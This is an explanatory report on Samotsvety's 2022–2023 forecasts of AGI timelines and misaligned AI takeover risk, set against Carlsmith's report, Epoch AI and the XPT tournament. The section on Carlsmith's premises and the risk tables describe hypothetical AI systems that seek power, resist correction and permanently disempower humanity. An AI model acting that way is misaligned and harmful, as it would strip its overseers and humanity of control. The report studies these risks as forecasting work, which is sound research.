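# Samotsvety's forecasts of AI risk and AGI timelines, September 2022 and January 2023

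## Who are Samotsvety, and what did they forecast in September 2022?

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record in online tournaments about geopolitics and technology. Its members practise judgmental forecasting, which means they research a question, debate it and estimate a probability, which is scored for accuracy once the outcome is known. In September 2022, eleven of them estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive and how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster for humanity. They defined AGI, very roughly, as AI that could stand in for human workers across the economy. Their main estimates, which can't be scored for a long time, included a 25% chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes first, and a 32% chance of AGI within twenty years. In January 2023 the group published somewhat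 earlier dates for AGI, under a different definition, but no new risk figures.

Samotsvety's members had track records that showed skill at forecasting other subjects, but only about half of them had any expertise in AI. People who study AI risk for a living, by contrast, may think about it for years without anyone measuring how well they forecast.

### The team and its record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety by forecasting as a team on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site that later became INFER. According to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the site gathers forecasts on science, technology and geopolitics for US government policymakers. Participants enter a probability with a short written reason and update it as news arrives.

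INFER scores them with the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters also use. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, gives the formula for a yes-or-no question as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The score measures error, so lower is better and zero is perfect. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36, while 99% scores 0.98. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really hold.

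A raw Brier score depends a lot on how hard the questions were, so INFER also compares each forecaster's score with the crowd's and adds up the differences over many questions. A negative total means the forecaster beat the crowd. Doing well on many questions improves the total more than doing well on a few.

On that measure the three founders came first in both 2020, with −0.912 against −0.062 for the runner-up, and 2021, with −3.259 against −0.889. INFER's own group of "Pro Forecasters" scored −0.267 in 2021. Samotsvety also reports that its members held the top four places on the site's overall leaderboard in mid-September 2022. Vox later wrote, in a passage reproduced on Samotsvety's *Media mentions* page, that the gap between those four and fifth place was bigger than the gap between fifth and tenth. The founders also did well on Good Judgment Open, another public site, where Yagudin's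 Brier score was 0.67 times the median, Sempere's 0.71 times and Lifland's 0.76 times.

Three people won the tournaments, but eleven answered the AI questions. The founders had recruited the others over time, mostly for their accurate forecasts and sensible comments on Good Judgment Open. A few came from INFER and from Metaculus, a third forecasting site, and some came through social connections. The eleven included a machine learning PhD student, a philosopher by training, an epidemiology student and someone who worked in finance. The team later listed four of them as superforecasters, a title that the company Good Judgment gives to highly accurate forecasters in its tournaments.

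Samotsvety (2023) noted that the group had earned its record mainly on geopolitical and technological questions whose answers were known within a year. Questions on the site, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, included whether Iran would strike US forces in the next six months and whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public during 2023. A forecaster can answer hundreds of these and learn from the results, but nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts about the year 2100. The record is therefore decent evidence that the forecasters are careful and calibrated, but much weaker evidence that this carries over to such long-range questions.

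### How the forecasts came about

On 1 September 2022 Lifland published *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book about the moral importance of the long-run future. MacAskill had put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. Lifland called that too low and gave 35%. Lifland also mentioned having expected Samotsvety to be very sceptical about AI taking power, but in the group's discussions almost everyone gave it at least a 5% chance by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

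In a comment on the review, Peter Wildeford asked for the actual numbers. The FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had also asked the group to make forecasts on three questions about AGI. Lifland sent the members a survey covering both requests and published the results on 9 September as *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* (2022).

The discussions that surprised Lifland had been about *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. The group went through it section by section over a few weekly meetings. Most members had read it, and those short of time had skimmed it or watched the accompanying talk.

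Carlsmith is concerned with what the report calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it understands the world well enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power over people. Carlsmith worries that such systems will tend to seek power whatever their objectives are, because power is useful for almost anything, and that, unlike a leaking reactor, they will resist attempts to correct them.

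The report breaks the worry into six premises and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones hold. Lifland's review did the same with a later deadline, so the two can be compared.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% |
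| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six together | about 5% | about 35% |

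Lifland's total is nearly seven times Carlsmith's. The extra thirty years explain little of the gap, since the first premise contributes a factor of only about 1.2. Most of it comes from the third and fifth premises, which together multiply the result by 3.75. On the third, Lifland thought that controlling an agent much more capable than oneself is very hard, and saw little in existing technical work to change that. On the fifth, Lifland thought few systems would be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to disempower humanity. Carlsmith saw a very big difference between those two outcomes, and more room for people to react in between.

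Both sets of numbers are uncertain. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to over 10%. Low and high values for the premises had given overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%.

### The five questions

Two of the questions came out of the exchange about Lifland's review. One was about the probability of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, in which AI systems with unintended goals permanently take power from humanity. The other was about transformative AI (TAI) by 2100. Carlsmith quotes the usual definition, from Holden Karnofsky, which defines TAI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effect on the world rather than on a particular list of abilities.

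The FTX Foundation's three questions were whether AGI would arrive within 20 years, whether it would arrive by 2100, and how likely an existential catastrophe from AI would be if AGI arrived by 2070. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have no say over anything.

The foundation's fullest definition of AGI is in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022), which announced an essay contest two weeks later. (The Future Fund was the foundation's grantmaking programme.) It defines AGI as AI that transforms the world about as profoundly as if, for any job a human can do, including managing companies, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AI need not take every job, or even be able to. For example, AI that changed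 the world as much by automating only science would probably count. AI that drives humanity extinct counts automatically, even though extinction would not show up as economic growth. The rest of this discussion refers to this as AGI (economic definition), to distinguish it from the Turing-test definition that the group used in January 2023.

The two sets of questions also treat earlier catastrophes differently. The takeover question assumes that no catastrophe happens before APS-AI arrives, and the TAI question assumes that none happens before TAI, so a forecaster who feared a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the 2040s had to set that fear aside. The FTX Foundation's questions make no such assumption, so there the same fear should lower the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2100.

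### The answers

For each question, Lifland gave an aggregate of all eleven forecasts, an aggregate of five selected members' forecasts, and the lowest and highest individual forecasts.

| Question | All (n=11) | Not highly engaged effective altruists before joining (n=5) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, if no catastrophe comes before TAI | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
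| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI (economic definition) arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI (economic definition) within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI (economic definition) by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The 38% chance of catastrophe assumes AGI by 2070 and covers anything AI might do to ruin humanity's future, including disasters in which no AI system seizes power, while the 25% covers only misaligned takeover. Samotsvety noted the catastrophe question's broader scope in a footnote, where Lifland added that misaligned takeover still accounted for most of the probability. The two figures are roughly consistent, since multiplying 38% by the 73% chance of AGI by 2100 gives about 28%, though this assumes that AGI in 2095 would be as dangerous as AGI in 2065.

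The forecasts for TAI and AGI by 2100 are hard to reconcile. If the two terms meant the same thing, the drop from 81% for TAI to 73% for AGI would imply roughly a 10% chance that a catastrophe happens first. But the highest forecast was 99.5% for TAI and 80% for AGI. If the same eleven people answered both questions, at least one of them thought TAI was almost certain and AGI was at least 19 points less likely. That person either thought an earlier catastrophe was fairly likely or read the two definitions quite differently, and the published figures don't show which.

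The separate column for five members shows a second aggregate, which Lifland computed for those who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and concern about AI is common in it. Samotsvety had recruited partly through friends, which tilted it towards the movement, and Lifland wanted to address the suspicion that its members might give high risk estimates because they had absorbed them from each other. Most of the five had little contact with the movement. One shared its outlook without being involved, and several had grown closer to it since joining.

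Their figures for risk are lower, 14% against 25% for takeover and 23% against 38% for catastrophe. Yet they were slightly more confident than the whole group that TAI and AGI would arrive by 2100, so they differed mainly on how dangerous the technology would be. One would expect this difference if the movement's culture had pushed the others' risk estimates up, but also if people had joined the movement because they found the arguments for risk convincing. Their 14% is still more than four times MacAskill's 3%.

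The Future Fund, which had commissioned three of the forecasts, was less worried than Samotsvety and expected AGI later. In the fund's contest announcement, Nick Beckstead gave 20% for AGI by January 2043, 60% for AGI by 2100, and 15% for extinction or a drastically curtailed future through loss of control, given AGI by 2070. The first two compare fairly directly with Samotsvety's 32% and 73%. The 15% covers fewer outcomes than Samotsvety's 38%, because it leaves out catastrophes that don't involve losing control of AI. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its estimates enough. FTX then went bankrupt, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

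### How Lifland combined the forecasts

For each question, Lifland removed the lowest and the highest forecast, then took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 25% becomes 1/3 and 50% becomes 1. The geometric mean of k numbers is the k-th root of their product. He then converted the resulting odds O back into a probability, which is O / (1 + O).

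An invented set of five forecasts shows the method at work: 3%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 91.5%.

1. Drop the 3% and the 91.5%, which leaves 10%, 25% and 50%.
2. Convert these to odds: 1/9, 1/3 and 1.
3. Multiply them to get 1/27, and take the cube root, which is 1/3.
4. Convert back: (1/3) / (4/3) = 25%.

A plain average of all five forecasts would have given 36%, because the 91.5% forecast raises it. The geometric mean of odds for all five gives 29%. The choice of method matters when forecasters disagree this much, but here it changes the result by at most 11 points, less than the 88 points between the highest and lowest forecasts.

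Working in odds helps capture differences between small probabilities. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk but barely changes an ordinary average. The method is also symmetrical, so if you separately combine everyone's probabilities that a takeover happens and that it doesn't, the two results add up to 100%.

Trimming matters much more in a small group than in a large one. It leaves nine of eleven forecasts, but only three of the five in the column for less engaged members, and those three may be different people from one question to the next. If the person at 50% in the invented set had said 80%, the result would have risen from 25% to about 35%. With nine forecasts left after trimming, the same change would have raised a 25% result only to about 28%. The 14% for takeover therefore depends on three people's forecasts, and if one of them had been more pessimistic that week, a good part of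 the gap with the full group could have closed.

### What the post left out

The post gave no reasons for the forecasts. Lifland said the forecasters hadn't had time to write any, and referred readers to the review of MacAskill's book for the reasoning behind Lifland's own, fairly similar numbers. That review explains only one person's view, and Lifland's estimate for takeover was 35%, higher than the aggregate of 25%. The reasons one forecaster said 3% and another said 91.5% remain unknown.

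The individual forecasts were also missing. With only the two ends of each range, a reader can't tell whether the other nine people clustered around 25% or split into optimists and pessimists. Either pattern could produce the same aggregate.

One reader asked under the post whether ranges this wide were normal for good forecasters on hard questions. In odds, 3% and 91.5% differ by a factor of about 350. Lifland had the impression that wide ranges are common on questions this difficult, and that they often come from deep differences in intuition that discussion does little to resolve. A narrow range would have been more worrying, since it might mean that people were copying each other. Lifland added that in a few cases there were one or two outliers at each end, with the other forecasts relatively close together. If so, trimming one forecast from each end would sometimes have left a second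 outlier in.

Yagudin replied that even one person's estimate moves around a lot on a topic like this, and quoted a footnote in which Carlsmith admits that the report's central figure varied between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Lifland had similarly warned in the review that more thought and discussion could move the 35% estimate for takeover to anywhere from 10% to 90%.

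## What changed in January 2023, and why?

Samotsvety's estimates changed with more thought, at least for when AGI would arrive. In January 2023 Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research group that forecasts the development of transformative AI, was reviewing published forecasts and asked Samotsvety to update its own. Members met on 21 January to discuss the question, and three of them, Misha Yagudin, Jonathan Mann and Nuño Sempere, published the results three days later. The eight people who submitted forecasts gave AGI, on average, a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

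### The Turing-test definition

The September question was about AI's effect on the world. In January, Samotsvety instead asked when someone would develop a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5% human" with access to experts. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with several people, and try to identify the machine. In an adversarial one, the judges try hard to catch the machine, and the people, called "confederates", try hard to show that they are human. A top-5% human is someone who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population.

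The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the confederates. With ten judges and six confederates, five judges would each have to rank it above two confederates. It could pass even if every judge ranked four confederates above it.

The group based this definition on a Metaculus question, apparently *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Its version drops "long" and "informed", which on Metaculus mean at least two hours of conversation and judges who know how AI systems tend to fail.

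Forecasters had doubts about the definition from the start. On the day of the meeting, Sempere (2023), in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, pointed out that quirks that hardly affect a machine's usefulness can still reveal that it is a machine. (The Voight-Kampff test picks out androids in the film *Blade Runner*.) Image models of the time drew bad hands and teeth, and language models wrote blandly and had no information about recent news. Sempere had nonetheless used an image model, DALL-E 2, to add a white shirt to a portrait, and liked the result enough to use it on social media. By this argument, AI could transform the economy long before it passed the test.

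The update conceded the point and told forecasters to read the definition "in spirit" rather than literally. A reader who posts as aogara wasn't satisfied, and commented that the definition could also fail in the other direction. An AI might pass the test and still have little economic impact, because of regulation or because it costs more than a human worker. It might also pose no existential risk, if it had no goals of its own or couldn't overpower anyone. Aogara asked for forecasts of things people can measure, such as economic growth, or the first year in which world energy consumption exceeds 130% of every earlier year's.

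Yagudin replied by quoting the "in spirit" instruction. Sempere replied that GDP is a bad measure because it misses much of the value that technology creates, such as Wikipedia's. Aogara accepted the instruction but still thought that people treat AGI too much as a single thing, when language, robotics and vision might advance at different speeds and carry different risks. The instruction probably stopped the forecasters from predicting when the last giveaway quirk would disappear. But it left each of the eight to decide what the spirit of the definition was, and they may have decided differently.

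### The eight forecasts

Each forecaster gave three probabilities, plus the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. This time Samotsvety published every answer, under an anonymous label. (There is no F2.)

| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39% | 75% | 78% | 2028 | 2034 | never |
| F3 | 28% | 70% | 87% | 2027 | 2039 | 2120 |
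| F4 | 26% | 58% | 93% | 2025 | 2039 | 2088 |
| F5 | 35% | 73% | 91% | 2025 | 2037 | 2075 |
| F6 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 2025 | 2035 | never |
| F7 | 33% | 65% | 80% | 2026 | 2037 | 2250 |
| F8 | 20% | 50% | 70% | 2026 | 2050 | 2200 |
| F9 | 23% | 44% | 67% | 2026 | 2060 | 2250 |
| Mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |

The most quoted figure, a 50% year of 2041, isn't very typical of the group. Six of the eight forecasters chose a year from 2034 to 2039. F8 and F9 chose 2050 and 2060, which pulled the mean up to 2041, though nobody chose a year between 2039 and 2050. The median is 2038.

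The mean 90% year of 2164 leaves out F1 and F6, the two forecasters who expected AGI soonest. Both thought the chance that AGI ever arrives was between 80% and 90%, because some other catastrophe might come first. F6 added that this danger grows as people put more advanced AI to use, for example in nuclear command and control. If one counts their answers as "never", there is no mean, and the median of the eight forecasters' answers is 2225.

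The post also lists 95% "confidence intervals", which describe how far the forecasters differed from each other. Each interval is the mean of their forecasts plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. The interval for the 50% year runs from 2024 to 2059, but this doesn't mean that the group was 95% sure AGI would arrive between those dates. The intervals are rough even as a measure of disagreement, since F9's 2060 falls outside this one and the one for the 90% year begins in 2008. The group's uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is much wider. It gave a 10% chance by 2026 and a 90% chance only by 2164.

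### How far the dates moved

In September the group had given a 32% chance of AGI (economic definition) within twenty years, by late 2042. Nobody gave a figure for 2042 in January, but a straight line between the January averages for 2030 (31%) and 2050 (63%) gives roughly 52% by late 2042. A reader called EdoArad fitted a curve to the answers that gives 51%, with each doubling of the time since 2022 adding about 15 points. The forecast for 2100 rose less, from 73% to 81%.

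Samotsvety's January 2023 update described the old figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones. That seems fair for 2100, but going from 32% to 52% more than doubles the odds. Epoch AI called the new timelines "significantly shorter".

The different method of averaging explains almost none of the change. The January figures are plain means, and Lifland's September method would have given nearly the same results (30%, 64% and 82%).

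A change in who took part could explain more. Samotsvety warned that members who find AI important or interesting might have been more likely to take part, but added that the participants were nearly the same as last time. The acknowledgements support this, naming ten people who joined the discussion or submitted forecasts, eight of whom had forecast in September. But three September forecasters were missing, and if they were the most sceptical, their absence alone would have raised the average. The change in participants can't be the whole explanation, because nobody gave more than 80% for AGI by 2100 in September and three people did in January. Only two of the ten were new, so at least one returning member raised their forecast.

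That member may still have been answering what felt like an easier question. AGI (economic definition) arrives when AI has transformed the world, while AGI (Turing-test definition) arrives when somebody develops a system that could pass the test, even if nobody has put it to work yet. If the transformation comes five years after such a system, the January figure to compare with September's 32% is the one for late 2037, about 44%, and the shift shrinks from 20 points to 12. If Sempere is right that machines will remain detectable long after they transform the economy, the correction goes the other way. With the transformation five years before such a system, the comparable figure is about 60%, and the shift grows to 28 points.

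Nobody asked the forecasters both questions at the same time, so it's unclear which correction is closer to the truth. The dates moved earlier, but the 20-point difference doesn't measure how much the group changed its mind. People quickly dropped this qualification. Issue #7 of Van der Merwe and Stafforini's newsletter, *Future Matters*, described the update as a shortening of timelines and didn't mention the new definition, although Stafforini had contributed to both rounds.

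### The group's reasons

The authors gave a short list of reasons for the change, without saying how much each one contributed.

The group said it had spent more time on the arguments on both sides, including how far to worry about selection effects in the arguments its members hear. This can't by itself explain why the dates moved earlier. If the members hear arguments mostly from people who think AGI is near, they should discount those arguments, which would push the dates later. Presumably the group discounted them less than before or found that other things outweighed the discount, but it doesn't say so in the post.

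A separate essay that Sempere published the same month, on why high estimates of AI risk seemed wrong, gives some idea of the discussion. Van der Merwe and Stafforini listed it as a "highly personal skepticism braindump". Sempere argued that a small and intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for worrying about AGI, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against, since people who find the idea absurd mostly do something else. Sempere also quoted from a casual conversation among Samotsvety members, one of whom compared the situation to Christian apologetics, where full-time apologists far outnumber full-time anti-apologists and so their side tends to look better argued whether or not it is true. Sempere mentioned that other members had counterarguments but didn't reproduce them. A reader of the essay replied that people had been arguing about AI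 risk for long enough to find most of the good points on both sides, so unequal effort now matters less.

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts, and the social pressure to accept them. In the essay, he gives about a 40% chance that building APS-AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. He adds that it doesn't seem particularly likely that AGI will arrive soon.

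This is hard to reconcile with the update that Sempere co-wrote, in which all eight forecasters reached 50% by 2060. Sempere may have thought APS-AI harder to build than a system that passes the test, or may have joined the discussion without submitting a forecast. Either way, the essay shows disagreement inside the group, more clearly about risk than about dates, since 10% is well below the September aggregate of 25% for takeover. I wouldn't make too much of this disagreement, because Sempere was mainly arguing against people who put the chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes at 70% or more, and the group's aggregate was also far below that.

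**Less reliance on base rates.** Some members still gave substantial weight to what the post calls "more skeptical probabilities" from Laplace's law and semi-informative priors. Both methods estimate when AGI will arrive mainly from how long people have tried and failed to build it, without using any information about how AI works.

Laplace's law adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after N failures the chance of success on the next try is 1/(N + 2). The example in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) counts each year without AGI as a failure, starting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field of AI began. By the end of 2021 there had been 65 failures, which gives a 1/67, or about 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2022. By the end of 2022 there had been 66, so the probability of twenty more is 67/87, or 77%, which leaves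 a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2042.

Laplace's law is flawed because it gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no failures yet. By that rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a figure based on how often comparably ambitious technologies have succeeded. Davidson's central choice was 1/300 for the first year. After 65 failures, the chance for the next year is 1/365, or about 0.3%, which is less than a fifth of what Laplace's law gives. Davidson also tried counting growth in researchers and computing power instead of years, which gives higher probabilities. The final estimate was about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other inputs that seemed plausible gave 1% to 18%.

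The table compares these methods with the group's forecast and with Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model. Cotra's model uses analogies with the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation training a transformative system would take, then projects when somebody could afford it. Definitions of AGI differ between some rows, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
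|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Laplace's law, after 66 failed years | 11% | 29% | 54% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

A forecaster's estimate can change a lot just from giving base rates less weight. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might think that AI progress points to a 75% chance of AGI by 2050. Giving that view and the semi-informative prior equal weight produces an estimate of 43%. Reducing the prior's weight to a fifth raises the estimate to 62%, even though the forecaster's view of AI progress is the same. Epoch AI thought this kind of shift was "a large factor" in the group's new dates.

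Davidson meant the method's output as a starting point for people to update on other evidence, so moving away from it is legitimate. How far to move is a judgment call, and the post doesn't defend the one the group made. Cotra's model, which does use trends in AI, gives only 8% by 2030. Switching from base rates to a model like that couldn't have brought anyone to 31%, so much of the short-term probability must come from the forecasters' own sense of how the next few years would go.

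The group said it now thought more about how AI would progress year by year, including the chance of a slowdown or of a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. This also gave the group reasons to expect AGI later. According to a footnote, AGI by 2030 would be "roughly 20% more likely" if China neither blockades nor invades the island. If that is a relative increase, the 31% becomes about 37%. This implies the group put the chance of a blockade or invasion by 2030 at one in six at least, because a smaller chance couldn't lower 37% to 31% even if a conflict made AGI by 2030 impossible.

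Members had spent a lot of time using the latest AI systems and had seen other people build applications on them. The authors didn't name any of these systems, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November, between the two forecasts. They also mentioned that Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI. Van der Merwe and Stafforini reported the investment as $10 billion.

This is the only item on the list that is news about AI itself. But forecasters in September surely expected better systems and more investment, so only the part that surprised them should have changed their forecasts, and the post doesn't identify that part. The investment is relevant because spending on training helps determine how soon AGI is affordable. Experience using the systems may have counted for more under the new definition than under the old one, because a fluent chatbot is better evidence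 about whether AI can pass a test based on conversation than about whether it can replace workers across the economy.

A reader asked whether the group was also making short-term forecasts about AI, which would show how much to trust the long-term ones. Yagudin had recorded some loose expectations about the next generation of language models and encouraged others to do the same, but didn't intend to share them on the forum.

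### Epoch's review and the 28% figure

Epoch AI first published its review with the September figures and then replaced them. David Atkinson, who co-wrote the review, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers instead of using the group's averages. A gamma distribution is a smooth curve often used for waiting times, and it gives a probability for every year instead of just a few. He then combined the eight curves using the geometric mean of odds.

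| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety's mean | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Atkinson's refit | 28% | 59% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |

Epoch AI's refit and the group's own numbers agree fairly well in the middle and less well at the ends. The refit puts the 10% year at 2024, earlier than any of the eight forecasters did, and reaches 90% sixty years sooner than the group's mean. One likely cause is that a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, whereas F1 and F6 had said that their probability would never reach 90%. Epoch AI warned that fitted values would misrepresent people's beliefs in some important ways. The refit is useful for comparing Samotsvety with other forecasts that Epoch AI processed in the same way, but the group's own numbers are a better guide to what its members thought.

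Later writers have used both figures. Samotsvety's forecast is often given as 28% by 2030, for example in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, which matches the refit. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which discusses a forecasting tournament on existential risk, gives the group's own 31%. Both figures come from the same eight people's forecasts and differ only in how those forecasts were processed.

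*Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023) covers five forecasts from explicit models and five from people's judgment. Sevilla cautioned that they don't all define AGI or TAI the same way, so any combination of them needs "an extra pinch of salt". Eight respondents at Epoch AI rated how much they trusted each forecast. Among the judgment-based forecasts, Samotsvety's received an average weight of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for the Metaculus community's and 0.08 for a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers. The weighted combination of the five judgment-based forecasts has a median of 2045, compared with 2089 for the combined models.

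Individual weights for Samotsvety ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and five of the eight respondents trusted it more than any other forecast in its category. Epoch AI attributed this to its team's familiarity with Samotsvety and relatively high trust in the group's forecasting ability. Since the evidence for that ability comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year, the 0.40 weight doesn't add much independent support for the dates.

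## Why was the group's estimate of AI risk so much higher than other forecasters'?

In a comment on the September post, a reader pointed out that the group's 25% for misaligned AI takeover was about ten times the 2% to 2.5% that Metaculus forecasters gave for an AI catastrophe. The reader asked whether one group was better or more biased, or whether forecasts like these were too unreliable to use. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since Metaculus asked how many people an AI disaster would kill, and AI systems could take power without killing many. But other forecasters have answered questions much closer to Samotsvety's, and most of them also gave far lower numbers.

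### Whose forecasts deserve weight?

Lifland replied that Metaculus deserved little weight on AI. The site rewards people for making shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions, and anyone can open an account. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of the people forecasting AI there had done as much work as reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also publishes a version that favours its stronger forecasters, but that version scored only slightly better on yes-or-no questions, at 0.438 against 0.426 for the whole community (higher is better). Another commenter mentioned a running joke that nobody loses points for failing to predict the end of the world, but thought the effect might be minimal.

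In the post, Lifland also ranked whose forecasts of AI risk he would defer to. He ranked highest the individuals with great judgment who had spent a very long time on the question, such as Carlsmith and Cotra, followed by Samotsvety's aggregates, then those of superforecasters, then AI experts with good judgment who hadn't thought much about the risk. He gave little weight to anything else, including surveys of AI researchers, who had given very different dates for human-level AI and for the automation of all labour. Yagudin took such surveys somewhat more seriously.

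This ranking isn't much of an argument for 25%, because Carlsmith, whom it puts above the group, was still only at "over 10%".

Lifland admitted he was biased, but he was pretty confident that the group had an advantage over superforecasters. No superforecaster had beaten the three founders on INFER. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance of no invasion, while Lifland gave 55%. Superforecasters had also given only a 14% chance that daily Covid cases in the Delta wave would pass 140,000, but cases peaked at about 150,000.

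A commenter objected that it's easy to find mistakes in any group's record if you look for them, and that a fair test would use questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed, but most superforecasts are private, so outsiders can't easily run that test. A superforecaster said that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to research every question deeply. The INFER result is decent evidence for Lifland's view, and the two mistakes are weak evidence for it.

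### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

While Samotsvety was working on its forecasts, a much larger group was answering similar questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, some on AI and some on other risks. According to Hadshar, they went through four stages in which they refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good ones.

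In 2022 nobody could score a forecast about 2100, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and scored better if those predictions were accurate. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
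| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither outcome is the same as misaligned AI takeover. A takeover might kill few people, and AI could kill a tenth of humanity without taking power, for example if terrorists used it to design a pathogen. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe came before APS-AI, but this has little effect on the comparison. The superforecasters gave about 9% to a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100, so leaving out those worlds would raise their 2.13% to at most about 2.3%.

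The participants who best predicted others' forecasts were even less worried. The median estimate for extinction was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring, and 0.24% among AI experts in their top fifth, of whom there were only five. I give this limited weight because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together, which would help them predict each other whether or not they are right about AI.

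### The closest comparisons

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, and defined it almost exactly as the FTX Foundation had for Samotsvety. Both groups were therefore using AGI (economic definition), and disagreement about when it will arrive doesn't affect the comparison. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes a similar question that Good Judgment's superforecasters answered. That question used the Future Fund's wording for the outcome, and presumably its definition of AGI too.

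| Forecasters | Outcome, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, all eleven | Existential catastrophe from AI | none | 38% |
| Samotsvety, five less engaged members | Existential catastrophe from AI | none | 23% |
| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction | 2100 | 1% |
| XPT superforecasters | Human extinction | 2200 | 3% |
| XPT AI experts | Human extinction | 2100 | 6% |
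| XPT AI experts | Human extinction | 2200 | 7% |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | Extinction or a drastically curtailed future, through loss of control of AGI | 2200 | 6% |

Among the XPT superforecasters who answered the follow-up, the figure for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Their doubts about whether AGI would come in time therefore explain part of their low unconditional numbers, but not why 1% is so far below the group's 38%.

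Part of the gap comes from a difference in definition. Samotsvety's 38% was for existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters' 3% was for extinction, which is narrower. This difference would explain the whole gap only if just one in thirteen or so of the catastrophes Samotsvety had in mind involved extinction by 2200. One reader of a later study, which used a definition close to extinction, thought that definition covered about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI. A quarter of Samotsvety's figure is 9.5%, still about three times the superforecasters' estimate.

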